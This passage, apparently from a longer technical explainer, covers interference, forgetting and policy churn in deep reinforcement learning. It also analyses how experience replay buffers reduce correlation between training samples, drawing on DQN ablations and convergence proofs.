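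The researchers also tracked the Llama model's loss on old and new training answers in the coding task. Both copies fitted the current batch about equally well, but the ordered copy overfitted to recent experience. Its loss on earlier batches levelled off and then crept up, while the shuffled copy's kept falling.

The experiment involves no bootstrapping, so the effect does not require changing targets. Neighbouring items are complete answers to randomly chosen problems, unlike the adjacent frames of an Atari trajectory, but the policy that wrote the answers drifts along the sequence. Shuffling also put some of the late answers at the start of training, an advantage no online learner can have.

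### How bootstrapping spreads the error

In the worked example, the error affected only the estimate for A. Bootstrapping would spread it to the states that lead to A. Suppose a state C comes just before A, with no reward in between and a discount factor of 0.99. C's target is 0.99 while the estimate for A is 1, but it falls to 0.04 after the agent has trained on B. The next time the agent updates C, it learns a wrong value even though the transition is accurate.

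Bootstrapping also interacts badly with the resemblance between consecutive states. Because $s_{t+1}$ looks like $s_t$, raising the estimate for $s_t$ raises the estimate for $s_{t+1}$ too, and with it the target. One update reduces the TD error by

$$\eta\,\delta\left[k(s_t,s_t) - \gamma\,k(s_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

instead of $\eta\,\delta\,k(s_t,s_t)$. If the two gradients are identical and $\gamma = 0.99$, each update removes only 1% as much of the error as it would with a fixed target. The estimate has to move by a hundred times the original TD error before the error disappears, and all that movement shifts estimates in other rooms as well.

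Many agents limit this with a target network, a copy of the value network that supplies the targets and that the agent updates only slowly or at intervals. The copy doesn't change where the estimates finally settle, but it limits how far they can move during a single stay. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that forgetting in RL depends strongly on how fast the target network changes, and that intermediate rates best balance stability and learning.

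### How the policy chooses its next data

The changed estimates also change the agent's behaviour. Suppose A is a state behind a door, and training on B has cut its estimate to 0.04. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will stop going through the door if any alternative has an estimate above 0.04. It then collects no more data from A, so the estimate stays wrong. The agent tends to correct overestimates, because it goes to A and gathers data that lower the estimate. Mnih and colleagues warned in 2013 that such feedback loops could leave the weights stuck at poor values or even make them diverge.

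Shen and colleagues observed a loop of this kind on cryptarithms, sums in which letters stand for digits. In their setup, a puzzle contributes to training only if the model answers it correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. A puzzle that the model forgets completely produces only wrong answers and stops contributing, even though the program still presents it as often as before. With ordinary RL, the share of training puzzles that contributed quickly fell to zero, and the model largely stopped improving within 150 steps. It ended at 31.8% on the test puzzles, compared with 58.6% for a run that also trained on stored successes, which let the model relearn puzzles it could no longer solve by sampling.

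Puzzles that the model always solves also drop out of the training data, so nothing maintains the model's ability to solve them. This does not fully explain the forgetting, because similar forgetting occurred in a further supervised experiment that kept those puzzles in the training data.

### Measuring interference in small control tasks

Much of the earlier work on interference in RL came from the University of Alberta. It used tasks with a few input variables, such as balancing a pole or getting an underpowered car up a hill. These tasks are tiny by current standards, but their small size let researchers run each setting dozens of times.

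Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid world with two unconnected 20 × 20 rooms. The best policy in one room is the opposite of the best policy in the other, but the agent's input includes the room number, so it can always tell the rooms apart. They moved a DQN agent from room one to room two a third of the way through training, and its performance in room one collapsed despite its replay buffer. A linear agent with separate features for each room kept its performance.

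In less tidy environments, researchers cannot simply test the old room, so Liu and colleagues designed a measure that an agent can compute while it learns. They take a batch of past transitions and compare the squared TD errors just before and just after an update:

$$\text{interference} = \max\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\delta_i^2(w_{t+1}) - \delta_i^2(w_t)\right],\; 0\right).$$

Squared TD errors include randomness in the target as well as the agent's mistakes. That randomness is about the same before and after the update, so most of it cancels in the difference, and with a target network it cancels exactly. The researchers average the measure within each phase of training, then take the mean of the worst tenth of phases, because a few bad phases can destabilise an agent whose average looks fine.

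Liu and colleagues trained 720 agents on two tasks, pole balancing (Cartpole) and swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot). Half had target networks. The agents also varied in buffer size, network width and the number of updates between policy changes. Among agents with target networks, those with more interference tended to have larger drops from their best performance so far. Agents without target networks had more interference, but they were often so unstable that they had little knowledge to lose, so the measure was not very informative for them. The correlation does not prove that interference caused the drops, and Liu and colleagues name exploration and the contents of the buffer as factors they did not control. They also held the policy fixed within each phase, which removes part of the feedback loop in an ordinary DQN agent.

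A simpler measure is the average cosine between the value gradients at pairs of states. *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues, 2020) computes it over every pair among 500 states. Because the measure leaves out the TD errors, it counts all overlap as interference, including overlap that helps.

The two measures gave opposite results for network width. Ghiassian and colleagues found that interference generally fell as they widened a single hidden layer from 5 to 75 units, while Liu and colleagues found that it tended to rise as they widened each layer from 64 to 512 units. The studies also used different width ranges and tasks. The cosine measurements come from predicting values under a fixed policy, and the others come from agents whose policies were still changing. Neither result establishes how width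 affects interference in larger agents.

### Making updates more local

If harm comes from overlap between dissimilar states, a network with less overlap should forget less, even without replay. *Two Geometric Input Transformation Methods for Fast Online Reinforcement Learning* (Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the overlap to the ReLU, the most common type of hidden unit. A ReLU outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged, so each unit responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a correction to it affects half of the input space.

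One of their remedies is tile coding, an old method that lays several offset grids over the inputs. Each grid contributes a 1 for the cell that contains the current state and a 0 for every other cell. With three grids of 4 × 4 cells, a state becomes a list of 48 numbers with three 1s in it. Distant states share no cells, and their features have an inner product of zero. In the worked example above, such features would have protected A completely. The other remedy maps the inputs onto a curved surface, such as a sphere with one extra dimension:

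$$f(x) = r\,\frac{(x, 1)}{\lVert (x,1)\rVert}.$$

A flat cut through a sphere can remove a small cap, so a ReLU unit can now respond to one small neighbourhood.

The 2018 experiments used each transition once, without replay. On Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, a network with raw inputs and 800 hidden units could not solve the task in 500 episodes. Networks of the same width with either transformation solved it. When a robot predicted collisions from 150 camera values, networks with raw and transformed inputs both worked, so that test gives no evidence that the method helps with richer inputs.

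The 2020 study tested whether the benefit remains when standard tools are also used. It compared raw, binned and tile-coded inputs in five learning systems, ranging from plain gradient descent to one with replay, the Adam optimiser and a target network, with 30 runs per setting. Binning and tile coding never reduced performance, usually sped up learning, and made the results less sensitive to the step size.

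Lo and Ghiassian (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference in Online Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Self-Organizing Maps*, localised the hidden layer instead of the inputs. They paired each hidden unit with one point in a self-organising map, a set of reference points that move towards the data as it arrives. They then scaled the unit's output by $e^{-d/\kappa}$, where $d$ is the distance from the current state to that point and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the output fades with distance. Units whose points lie far from the current state therefore contribute little and change little. Without replay, this agent did better on Mountain Car than agents with a replay buffer and a target network. On the harder Lunar Lander task, it matched the best of those agents.

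The researchers also measured how much hidden-unit activity overlapped between states in Mountain Car:

| Agent | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Self-organising map, no replay | 0.108 |
| Replay and target network, adaptive step sizes | 0.169 |
| No replay, plain gradient descent | 0.174 |
| No replay, adaptive step sizes | 0.274 |
| Replay and target network, plain gradient descent | 0.416 |

Replay did not consistently make the network more local. An agent that used replay had the largest overlap in the table, but in the 2020 study, the system with replay, Adam and a target network had less gradient overlap than the plain network. If replay reduces overwriting without reducing overlap, it probably does so by mixing old and new states so that their shifts offset each other.

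Liu and colleagues trained agents directly for low interference. Their "online-aware" algorithms choose weights that will still have low error after several further updates. In the version that worked best, the agent copies its weights, runs 5 to 20 ordinary updates on the copy with random batches, and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the result. In agents without target networks, this reduced interference and performance drops and raised returns over 30 runs. Using batches 10 to 40 times larger generally did badly and in two cases increased interference, so averaging over more data did not give the same benefit in these tasks. Agents with target networks had less interference to reduce, and the gain was clear on Cartpole but slight on Acrobot.

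### Why sparse features are not enough

A natural way to reduce overlap is to keep most hidden units at zero for any given input. Lan and colleagues show that this is sufficient only when the features are fixed. For a network with one hidden layer, unit activation function $\sigma$ and output weights $u_i$, the overlap between inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x,x') = \sum_i \sigma(z_i)\,\sigma(z'_i) + (x^\top x' + 1)\sum_i u_i^2\,\sigma'(z_i)\,\sigma'(z'_i),$$

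where $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the total inputs to unit $i$ and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function. Lan and colleagues write the second sum as a product of two sums, which is not exact, but both versions vanish when no unit has a non-zero slope at both inputs.

Sparse outputs make the first sum small, but the second, which comes from learning the features themselves, can stay large. The tanh function, for instance, outputs 0 at an input of 0, where its slope is steepest. A unit can therefore output 0 for a state while changes to its incoming weights still change the network's output for that state.

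They therefore propose the elephant function, a bump-shaped activation function, $h / (1 + |x/a|^d)$, that is close to zero and nearly flat outside a window of width $2a$. To test it, they trained a network on 200 points of a sine curve, presented once each from left to right, with 10 updates per point. The mean squared error over the whole curve afterwards was 0.47 with ReLU units, 0.41 with a method that makes only the outputs sparse, and 0.008 with elephant units. Always predicting zero would give 0.5, only slightly worse than the ReLU network.

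The results carry over to DQN. On four small tasks, networks with other activation functions performed much worse as the buffer shrank from 10,000 transitions to 32, while elephant networks continued to perform well. On 10 Atari games with a buffer of a million transitions, the elephant function improved both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger DQN variant, so less overlap helps even when the training mix is broad. The drawback is that the window has to be tuned, and there is no rule for choosing it in advance. The best value was about 0.1 in *Battlezone* and about 1.2 in *Q\*bert*.

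### Churn

Because of interference, every update also changes outputs for states outside the training batch. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an update changes the preferred action, the one with the highest value. In two Atari agents, a DQN variant and a recurrent agent with 192 parallel actors, one gradient update changed it in about 9% and 6% of states, respectively. DQN makes about ten million updates, so at that rate the preferred action in an average state switches about a million times. In *Pong*, it still switched in about 5% of states at every update after the agent had stopped improving. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

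Schaul and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause of churn is deep learning with high-variance updates, rather than correlated data. They took a trained agent, fixed its data distribution and continued training, and churn stayed high. It also stayed high when they replaced bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they froze most of the network, which made learning linear. Training on random batches from a buffer therefore still changes the network's predictions for states outside the batch. When the network trains on a trajectory in order, though, successive updates can change those predictions in the same direction for hundreds of steps.

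Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive churn from the gradient product described above and trace its effects through training. A shift in value estimates changes which action looks best, and therefore the policy. The new policy alters the values that serve as targets, and the next update starts from both errors. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, but only for states in the current batch, so the policy can move beyond that limit in other states.

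Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty on a second, separately drawn batch $B'$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|B'|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B'}\left(Q_{w_t}(s,a) - Q_{w_{t-1}}(s,a)\right)^2 .$$

The penalty discourages changes between consecutive versions of the network on states that the main update did not target. A similar penalty applies to the policy. The effect was large for PPO with networks four times the usual width, trained for 10 million steps on simulated walking robots. The average return over six seeds rose from 3,014 to 4,917 on Ant, from 2,998 to 4,831 on Humanoid and from 3,795 to 4,668 on Walker2d. For agents that learn both a policy and action values off-policy, limiting policy churn often helped, while limiting value churn helped only slightly, possibly because a target network already partly limited it.

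Churn also helps agents explore. Schaul and colleagues removed random exploratory actions from their DQN variant, and it still learned well in many games because its constantly changing preferences led it to new states. When they also had the agent act with a target network that changed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. But refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates retained most of the benefit, so these agents have far more churn than exploration requires.

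## How a replay buffer works and how far it removes correlation

A replay buffer changes which transitions the network trains on at each step, while the agent collects them in the same order as before. The agent still spends 450 steps in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its training batch at step 450 can contain transitions from much earlier play. This should reduce both harms of correlated experience, since a mixed batch gives a less noisy average and keeps old situations in training. The benefit depends on the buffer's length relative to how long samples stay correlated.

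### Reuse as the original motive

Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, gave experience replay its name. Lin's agents had to survive in a simulated world with food, obstacles and moving enemies. Ordinary Q-learning used each experience for one adjustment and then discarded it. Lin thought this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others damage the agent. An agent with replay stores its experiences and presents them to the learning algorithm repeatedly, as if they were happening again. Lin warned that old experiences would mislead the agent if the rules of the environment changed quickly.

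Lin's argument was about reuse and how fast value spreads back from a reward, not correlation between samples. Lin also suggested replaying a sequence backwards. On a deterministic path of 450 steps to the key, with a table of values and a learning rate of 1, replaying the path in its original order moves the reward's value back one state per pass, so the agent needs 450 passes, or 202,500 updates. Drawing single transitions at random takes the same number of updates on average, because the value moves back another state only when one particular transition out of 450 is drawn. Replaying the path backwards takes one pass of 450 updates, because each state's successor already has its final value.

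### DQN's replay loop

Mnih and colleagues combined replay with a deep network in 2013. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. It picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. During training, $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays there.
2. It carries out the action and stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in the buffer. Once the buffer holds $N$ transitions, each new one overwrites the oldest.
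3. It draws 32 transitions from the buffer, each with equal probability.
4. For each of them it computes the target $r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b)$, or just $r$ if the game ended there.
5. It takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between the targets and the current estimates.

The buffer held the most recent million frames. If the agent stores one frame per action, that is about 18.5 hours of play. In a buffer of $N$ transitions, each transition stays for $N$ steps. The agent draws 32 stored transitions at each step, so it uses each one 32 times on average, whatever the size of the buffer.

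Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published the better-known version of DQN two years later, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). This version made one update after every fourth action, which cut the average number of times each transition was used to eight. It also computed the targets with a target network, which the agent refreshed every 10,000 updates.

A replay buffer makes the training data change more slowly. Suppose the agent enters the second room and stays for 450 steps. Without a buffer, every update during the stay uses data from the second room. With a buffer of 10,000 transitions, the stay replaces only 4.5% of the stored data, and with a buffer of a million it replaces 0.045%. But a buffer of 10,000 holds 11 minutes of play, so if the agent stays away from the first room for longer than that, the buffer no longer contains any transitions from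 it.

### Why replay needs off-policy learning

Stored transitions come from older versions of the policy. An off-policy method such as Q-learning can still use them, because the reward and next state depend only on the environment once the state and action are given. SARSA's targets would reflect the old policy, and policy gradients have a similar problem because they average over actions from the current policy.

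Lin dealt with this by replaying an action only if the current policy would still choose it with at least a minimum probability. For an agent that learned state values and a policy, a threshold of 0.2 worked best, and the results depended strongly on the threshold. Q-learning performed similarly with thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, but badly with no threshold.

Tabular Q-learning would not have needed the filter, since replaying bad actions does it no harm. Lin's explanation was that the network shares weights across states and actions, so training on bad experiences many times in a row also lowers its estimates for other states and actions. This is the overwriting described in the previous section, here caused by replay itself. DQN replays everything without a filter, but its random batches make long runs of similar bad experiences unlikely.

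### What happened when DQN lost its buffer

The 2015 paper tested the buffer and the target network by removing each of them separately and both together. The researchers trained agents on five games for 10 million frames, tried three learning rates, and evaluated each agent every 250,000 frames. The scores below are the highest averages reached:

| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
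|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| *Enduro* | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| *River Raid* | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Among agents with a target network, replay multiplied the score by 2.6 (*River Raid*) to 31 (*Breakout*). Removing replay lowered the score more than removing the target network did in four games, but less in *Seaquest*.

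The target network still helps an agent that has replay, because shuffling transitions does not separate $s$ from $s'$ within each one. However random the batch is, an update at $s$ can still change the value estimate at $s'$, and so change its own target.

The ablation is strong evidence that DQN needs its buffer, but it doesn't show why. Removing the buffer at once puts the data back in temporal order, stops transitions from being reused and narrows the range of situations in each batch. The ablation also ran for 10 million frames, a fifth of the length of the paper's main experiments, and a short run favours an agent that uses each transition in more updates.

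### The correlation between two replayed batches

The replay buffer's effect on correlation can be calculated separately. *Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers* (Di Castro Shashua, Mannor and Di Castro, 2022) treats the buffer as a device that takes in one random sequence and outputs another.

Let $z_t$ be the update that the transition at time $t$ would produce by itself, for example one component of its gradient. Suppose the policy and the weights are fixed, so that the covariance $C_Z(k)$ between two such updates depends only on the number of steps $k$ between them. The buffer holds the last $N$ transitions, and $Y_t$ is the average of $z$ over a random batch of $K$ of them. We want to find the covariance between $Y_t$ and $Y_{t+\tau}$, the average over a batch drawn separately $\tau$ steps later.

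Take one transition from each batch. The first lies $i$ steps back from time $t$ and the second lies $j$ steps back from time $t+\tau$, so they are $\tau + i - j$ steps apart. Both $i$ and $j$ are equally likely to be any number from 0 to $N-1$, which gives $N^2$ equally likely pairs. Of these, $N - |d|$ pairs have $i - j = d$. All $N$ pairs with $i = j$ give $d = 0$, for example, while only one pair gives $d = N-1$. Averaging the covariance over all pairs yields

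$$C_Y(\tau) = \sum_{|d|<N}\frac{N-|d|}{N^2}\;C_Z(\tau + d).$$

The expected covariance between the two batch averages does not depend on the batch size $K$, because it is an average over the $K^2$ pairs that take one transition from each batch, and every pair has the same expected covariance.

The covariance falls by a factor of $N$, as the paper states, if the original updates are independent, but it falls by less if they are correlated. At $\tau = 0$ the formula equals the variance of the average over the whole buffer, which is $\sigma^2$ divided by the buffer's effective sample size. With the correlation of $0.99^k$ used earlier, a buffer of 1,000 transitions has an effective sample size of 5.6. Two batches drawn from it therefore have a covariance of $0.18\sigma^2$, a reduction by a factor of 5.6 instead of 1,000.

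### How much a batch of 32 is worth

The variance of a single batch has an extra part, the luck of which transitions the agent happened to draw. For a batch of $K$ different transitions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left[1 + (K-1)\,\bar\rho\right],$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two different transitions in the buffer. At $N = 1{,}000$, $\bar\rho$ is 0.178. The bracket is then 6.53, so the effective sample size of a batch of 32 is 32/6.53, or 4.9. The same calculation for larger buffers gives:

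| Buffer size | Playing time | Effective size of whole buffer | Effective size of a batch of 32 | Correlation between successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 seconds | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 11 minutes | 51 | 19.9 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 hours | 5,026 | 31.8 | 0.006 |

A batch of 32 consecutive transitions has an effective size of 1.1, so even the smallest buffer is a large improvement. A batch of 32 drawn from a buffer of a million transitions is almost as good as 32 independent samples.

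The small buffer limits the batch because it contains so little independent data. Even a batch of all 1,000 transitions would be equivalent to only 5.6 independent samples, and a batch of 32 already gets most of that. The last column also matters because learning averages over many batches. With the small buffer, 88% of the variance of a batch comes from the buffer's own deviation from the long-run average. The next batch from the same buffer shares that deviation, so it adds little new information.

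These numbers apply to updates that are as strongly correlated as neighbouring returns. If the value function is exactly right, successive TD errors are uncorrelated, so a batch of 32 consecutive TD errors would already be worth 32 independent samples and a buffer could not reduce its noise. Replay would still change which states the network trains on, and therefore how much its updates overwrite what it has already learned.

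### The total covariance does not change

The formula also gives the covariance at longer lags. For a buffer of 10,000, in units of $\sigma^2$:

| Steps apart | Single transitions in order | Batches from the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.018 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Batches up to about 390 steps apart covary less than single transitions the same distance apart. Beyond that they covary more, because even batches 1,000 steps apart come from buffers that share 90% of their contents. The covariance between batches falls almost linearly with distance and nearly vanishes once the agent has replaced the whole buffer.

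Adding up the formula over all lags, positive and negative, gives

$$\sum_{\tau} C_Y(\tau) = \sum_{d}\frac{N-|d|}{N^2}\;\sum_{\tau} C_Z(\tau + d) = \sum_{\tau} C_Z(\tau).$$

The inner sum runs over every lag, so shifting it by $d$ doesn't change it, and the weights $(N-|d|)/N^2$ add up to 1. In the example, the total is $199\sigma^2$ with or without the buffer. Replay spreads the high covariance from a few hundred steps thinly over $N$ steps. Random sampling adds a little to this total, less than $\sigma^2/32$ for batches of 32.

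The total determines the precision of a long average. Over $T$ updates, the variance of the average is about $199\sigma^2/T$ in both cases, because both averages use essentially the same $T$ transitions with nearly equal weights. Replay adds no information about the environment. In the earlier example, 12% of 2,048-step runs never reach a rare state, so a buffer filled by one run of that length has the same chance of containing nothing from that state.

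### What spreading the correlation does for a learner

If replay adds no information, it has to help by making better use of the information the agent already has. A learner with a constant learning rate gives most weight to its latest updates instead of averaging over a long history, so covariance at short lags hurts it most. Replay reduces this short-lag covariance.

Take the single value $v$ from the earlier section, which moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new target. The table gives its long-run variance as a percentage of the variance of one target, first for targets in order and then for batches of 32 from a buffer of 10,000:

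| Learning rate | Targets in order | Replayed batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 2.1% |
| 0.001 | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.99% | 0.73% |

The difference is very large at a high learning rate and almost disappears when the learning rate is so low that the learner averages over as many steps as the buffer holds. Without replay, a learning rate of 0.0002 also brings the variance to about 2%. For this one number, replay with a high learning rate has about the same effect as a low learning rate without replay, including the slow response to change. This supports the explanation that replay averages out large updates. Lowering the learning rate is a less attractive option for a deep network, which needs many sizeable updates to learn its features. Replay lets the network make those updates while keeping each one close to the average over the buffer.

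Replay also reduces the bias of learning with a constant step size on a trajectory. In the two-state regression by Bresler and colleagues, the best weight is −0.2, but SGD with a step size of 0.1 and stays of about 100 steps in each state settled at an average of +0.098. If the learner instead trained on one random draw per step from a buffer, it would fit the mixture of states in the buffer, and its average weight would be about −0.17 for a buffer of 1,000 and −0.197 for 10,000. Some bias remains because the buffer rarely holds equal numbers of the two states, and an excess of one shifts the weight further than an equal excess of the other.

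### A proof for one kind of regression

These calculations explain why replay should help, but they don't bound the error of a complete learning algorithm. Bresler and colleagues proved such a bound in 2020 for regression on a Gaussian autoregressive chain, a standard model of a slowly drifting input:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x_t + \varepsilon\,g_{t+1}.$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and $g_{t+1}$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $1/d$ in each component. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the input barely changes in one step. The mixing time $\tau$ is of order $\log(d)/\varepsilon^2$. The learner predicts a target that is a fixed linear function of $x_t$ plus independent noise.

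Ordinary SGD is slow on this chain because each update corrects the prediction along the direction of the current input, and the next input points almost the same way, leaving little to correct. The paper shows that the error from the initial weights shrinks by a fraction of at most $\varepsilon^2/d$ per step. SGD therefore needs at least about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is no better than keeping one sample per mixing time and ignoring the rest.

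Their replay algorithm cuts the stream into consecutive buffers. It drops the first part of each buffer, so that what remains is nearly independent of the buffer before. It then makes $B$ updates, each on one random draw from the $B$ remaining samples, and moves on to the next buffer. At the end it averages the weights that it had after each buffer in the second half of training. With $\kappa$ for the condition number, which equals $d$ on this chain, and leaving out constants and some logarithms, the two parts of the error are

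$$\exp\left(-\frac{T\log d}{\kappa\sqrt{\tau}}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d\sqrt{\tau}}{T}.$$

For SGD without replay, the first expression has $\tau$ in place of $\sqrt{\tau}$. SGD with replay therefore needs about $d/\varepsilon$ samples to get past the start-up phase. Ignoring constants, with $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 without replay.

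The square root comes from the number of directions in which the inputs vary. Any $B$ successive inputs vary enough to learn from in roughly $\varepsilon B$ directions, and $B$ random draws are enough to reduce the error in those directions by a constant factor. Independent inputs would cover about $B$ directions, so replay does not reach the rate for independent data.

The algorithm makes $B$ updates on $B$ samples, so it uses each kept sample once on average and never draws about 37% of them. Since it doesn't reuse samples more than SGD does, its gain over SGD must come from the order of the samples. This is a clear case of breaking up correlation helping by itself, because the task involves neither bootstrapping nor forgetting rooms the agent has left.

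The theorem requires $\varepsilon \le 0.21$, a buffer size $B$ of at least $1/\varepsilon^7$ samples and an input dimension of order $B^4$. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.21$, where neighbouring samples are least correlated, this means a buffer of about 55,500 samples and a dimension of around $10^{19}$. The algorithm must also know $\varepsilon$ to set the buffer size. The researchers' simulation, averaged over 100 runs, used a much smaller buffer and dimension than the theorem requires, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a buffer of 10,000 and 10 dimensions. Replay still beat both SGD and the method that drops samples, and the error started to fall when the theory predicts, so the conditions probably reflect the proof technique more than the algorithm.

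The result does not extend to every chain, because the worst-case bounds from the earlier section apply to any algorithm, with or without a buffer, and include the full mixing time. This algorithm also does not have a sliding buffer like DQN's, in which new transitions continually replace old ones during training.

### Spacing samples without knowing the mixing time

Dropping samples requires a guess at the mixing time, but the Multiscale Experience Replay algorithm of Nakul and colleagues does not. It goes through a buffer of $B$ samples in several epochs. In epoch $k$ it makes $2^k$ updates, on samples $B/2^k$ steps apart. With a buffer of 1,024, the first epoch uses two samples 512 steps apart, the fifth uses 32 samples 32 steps apart, and the tenth goes through all 1,024 in order. Each epoch starts from new weights that do not depend on earlier epochs.

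Early epochs use few samples that are nearly independent, and late epochs use many that are correlated. Some epoch in between has roughly the right gap, whatever the mixing time is. Write $\tau_M$ for the researchers' effective mixing time, the number of steps after which the conditional bias has become small. The noise part of the squared error after an epoch of $T_k$ updates is then proportional, apart from logarithms, to

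$$\frac{1}{T_k}\left(1 + \frac{\tau_M}{B/T_k}\right) = \frac{1}{T_k} + \frac{\tau_M}{B}.$$

The first term on the right is the rate for independent samples. The second is a floor that depends only on the buffer. For a buffer of 131,072 samples and an effective mixing time of 100, the bound compares with that for learning in order, which is about $(1+\tau_M)/T$, as follows:

| Updates | Gap between samples | Multiscale replay | The same number of updates in order |
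|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,024 | 0.0086 | 0.79 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.0017 | 0.099 |
| 8,192 | 16 | 0.00088 | 0.012 |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.00077 | 0.00077 |

After 1,024 updates, multiscale replay is within a factor of about 2.3 of the final value, which learning in order reaches only at the end. Counting the earlier epochs roughly doubles the number of updates. Both methods reach the same final value because they have the same data. Multiscale replay saves computation but does not get more information out of the trajectory, as the unchanged total covariance would suggest.

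A second theorem compares the algorithm with SGD on independent samples. If the gap is $\beta$ effective mixing times, the expected errors of the two differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}\,e^{-\beta}$. For $T = 1{,}000$ updates, a gap of about 10 effective mixing times makes the difference smaller than a constant divided by 1,000. The theorem requires a step size of at most about $1/T$ and a chain whose dependence on its starting state fades over time, under a measure that accounts for the distance between states.

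The algorithm does not need the mixing time as an input, but its guarantee holds only if the buffer exceeds a bound proportional to $\tau_M$. For value estimation, that bound also grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Choosing the step sizes requires other constants of the problem, such as how strongly the average update pulls towards the solution. The theorem assumes that this pull exists everywhere, which is true for on-policy TD learning with linear features and for some regression models, but not for neural networks in general. It also assumes that the conditional bias shrinks geometrically and that the solution lies within a known distance of the starting point.

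The experiments compared multiscale replay with TD learning on the samples in order and TD learning on every fifth sample. Each method estimated values for a fixed policy on a chain of 30 states with 16 features, using a discount factor of 0.8 and a stored trajectory of 150,000 samples. When the chain stayed in each state for about 9 steps on average, multiscale replay came closest to learning from independent samples. When the average stay rose to about 19 steps, the method that skipped samples did much worse, while multiscale replay did about as well as before.

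However, a gap of five is too short for either chain, and the researchers kept it fixed instead of tuning it. The comparison therefore shows how much a poorly chosen gap hurts skipping, not how well skipping can perform. Multiscale replay also did better than both alternatives on a logistic regression with 1,000 input features and 10,000 samples.

### Replaying in reverse order

Lin suggested backward replay because value then spreads faster. It turns out to remove a source of bias as well. Suppose the next state is $x_{t+1} = a x_t + \xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is fresh noise, and a learner estimates the number $a$ by SGD with step size $\alpha$. Its error $e$ changes at each update as

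$$e \leftarrow (1-\alpha x_t^2)\,e + \alpha\,\xi_t x_t .$$

Each noise term enters the error and then shrinks with every later update. If the learner goes through the data in order, the noise from step $t$ ends up as

$$\alpha\,\xi_t x_t\prod_{s>t}(1-\alpha x_s^2).$$

The later states $x_s$ contain $\xi_t$ because that noise affected the trajectory. The product therefore depends on $\xi_t$, and the expected contribution is not zero. For a positive $a$ and a small step size, this contribution makes the estimate of $a$ too low on average.

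In reverse order, the updates applied after the one for step $t$ use earlier states, so the product runs over $s < t$. These states were fixed before $\xi_t$ occurred, so its expected contribution is exactly zero. A similar argument applies to TD learning when the features can represent the true values, since the TD error then has mean zero given everything up to $s_t$.

Nakul and colleagues mention two analyses that use this idea. Kowshik and colleagues used it in 2021 to identify linear systems like the one above, and in 2022 Nagaraj and colleagues used the structure of reverse replay to bound the number of samples Q-learning needs.

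The cancellation relies on fresh noise at every step and a model that can fit the truth. The two-state regression violates the second condition, because no single weight fits both states. Its chain is also statistically the same forwards and backwards, so replaying a long trajectory in reverse would leave the average weight at about +0.098, removing none of the bias. Random draws from a buffer remove most of it. Reversal also cancels dependence only within a buffer. The first states of the next buffer still depend on noise from the end of the last one, so buffers must be long compared with the mixing time or have gaps between them.

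### What remains unproved when the policy changes

The results for regression and value estimation assume that a fixed process generates the data. Di Castro Shashua and colleagues also prove that a complete agent with a replay buffer converges while its policy changes. The agent is a linear actor-critic, which learns state values as a weighted sum of fixed features and adjusts a policy with the TD errors. At each step it draws a random batch from the buffer and updates the value weights and the policy to maximise the average reward per step.

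The proof uses the fact that if the chain filling a sliding buffer can reach every state and does not cycle, the buffer's contents and the random batch together have the same properties, so standard convergence theory applies. If the step sizes shrink over time, faster for the policy than for the values, and the error in the value estimates is small, the policy ends up near a stable point.

The theorem gives no rate, so it does not show how much faster or slower the agent learns with a buffer. It also does not address the problem of old data, because the researchers prove that the value estimates converge for a fixed policy, and in that limit every transition in the buffer comes from the same policy. A real agent with a constant learning rate and a million stored transitions may be training on data from a policy it stopped using hours earlier. The theorem also assumes that every policy the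 agent might adopt visits all states, which does not hold in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

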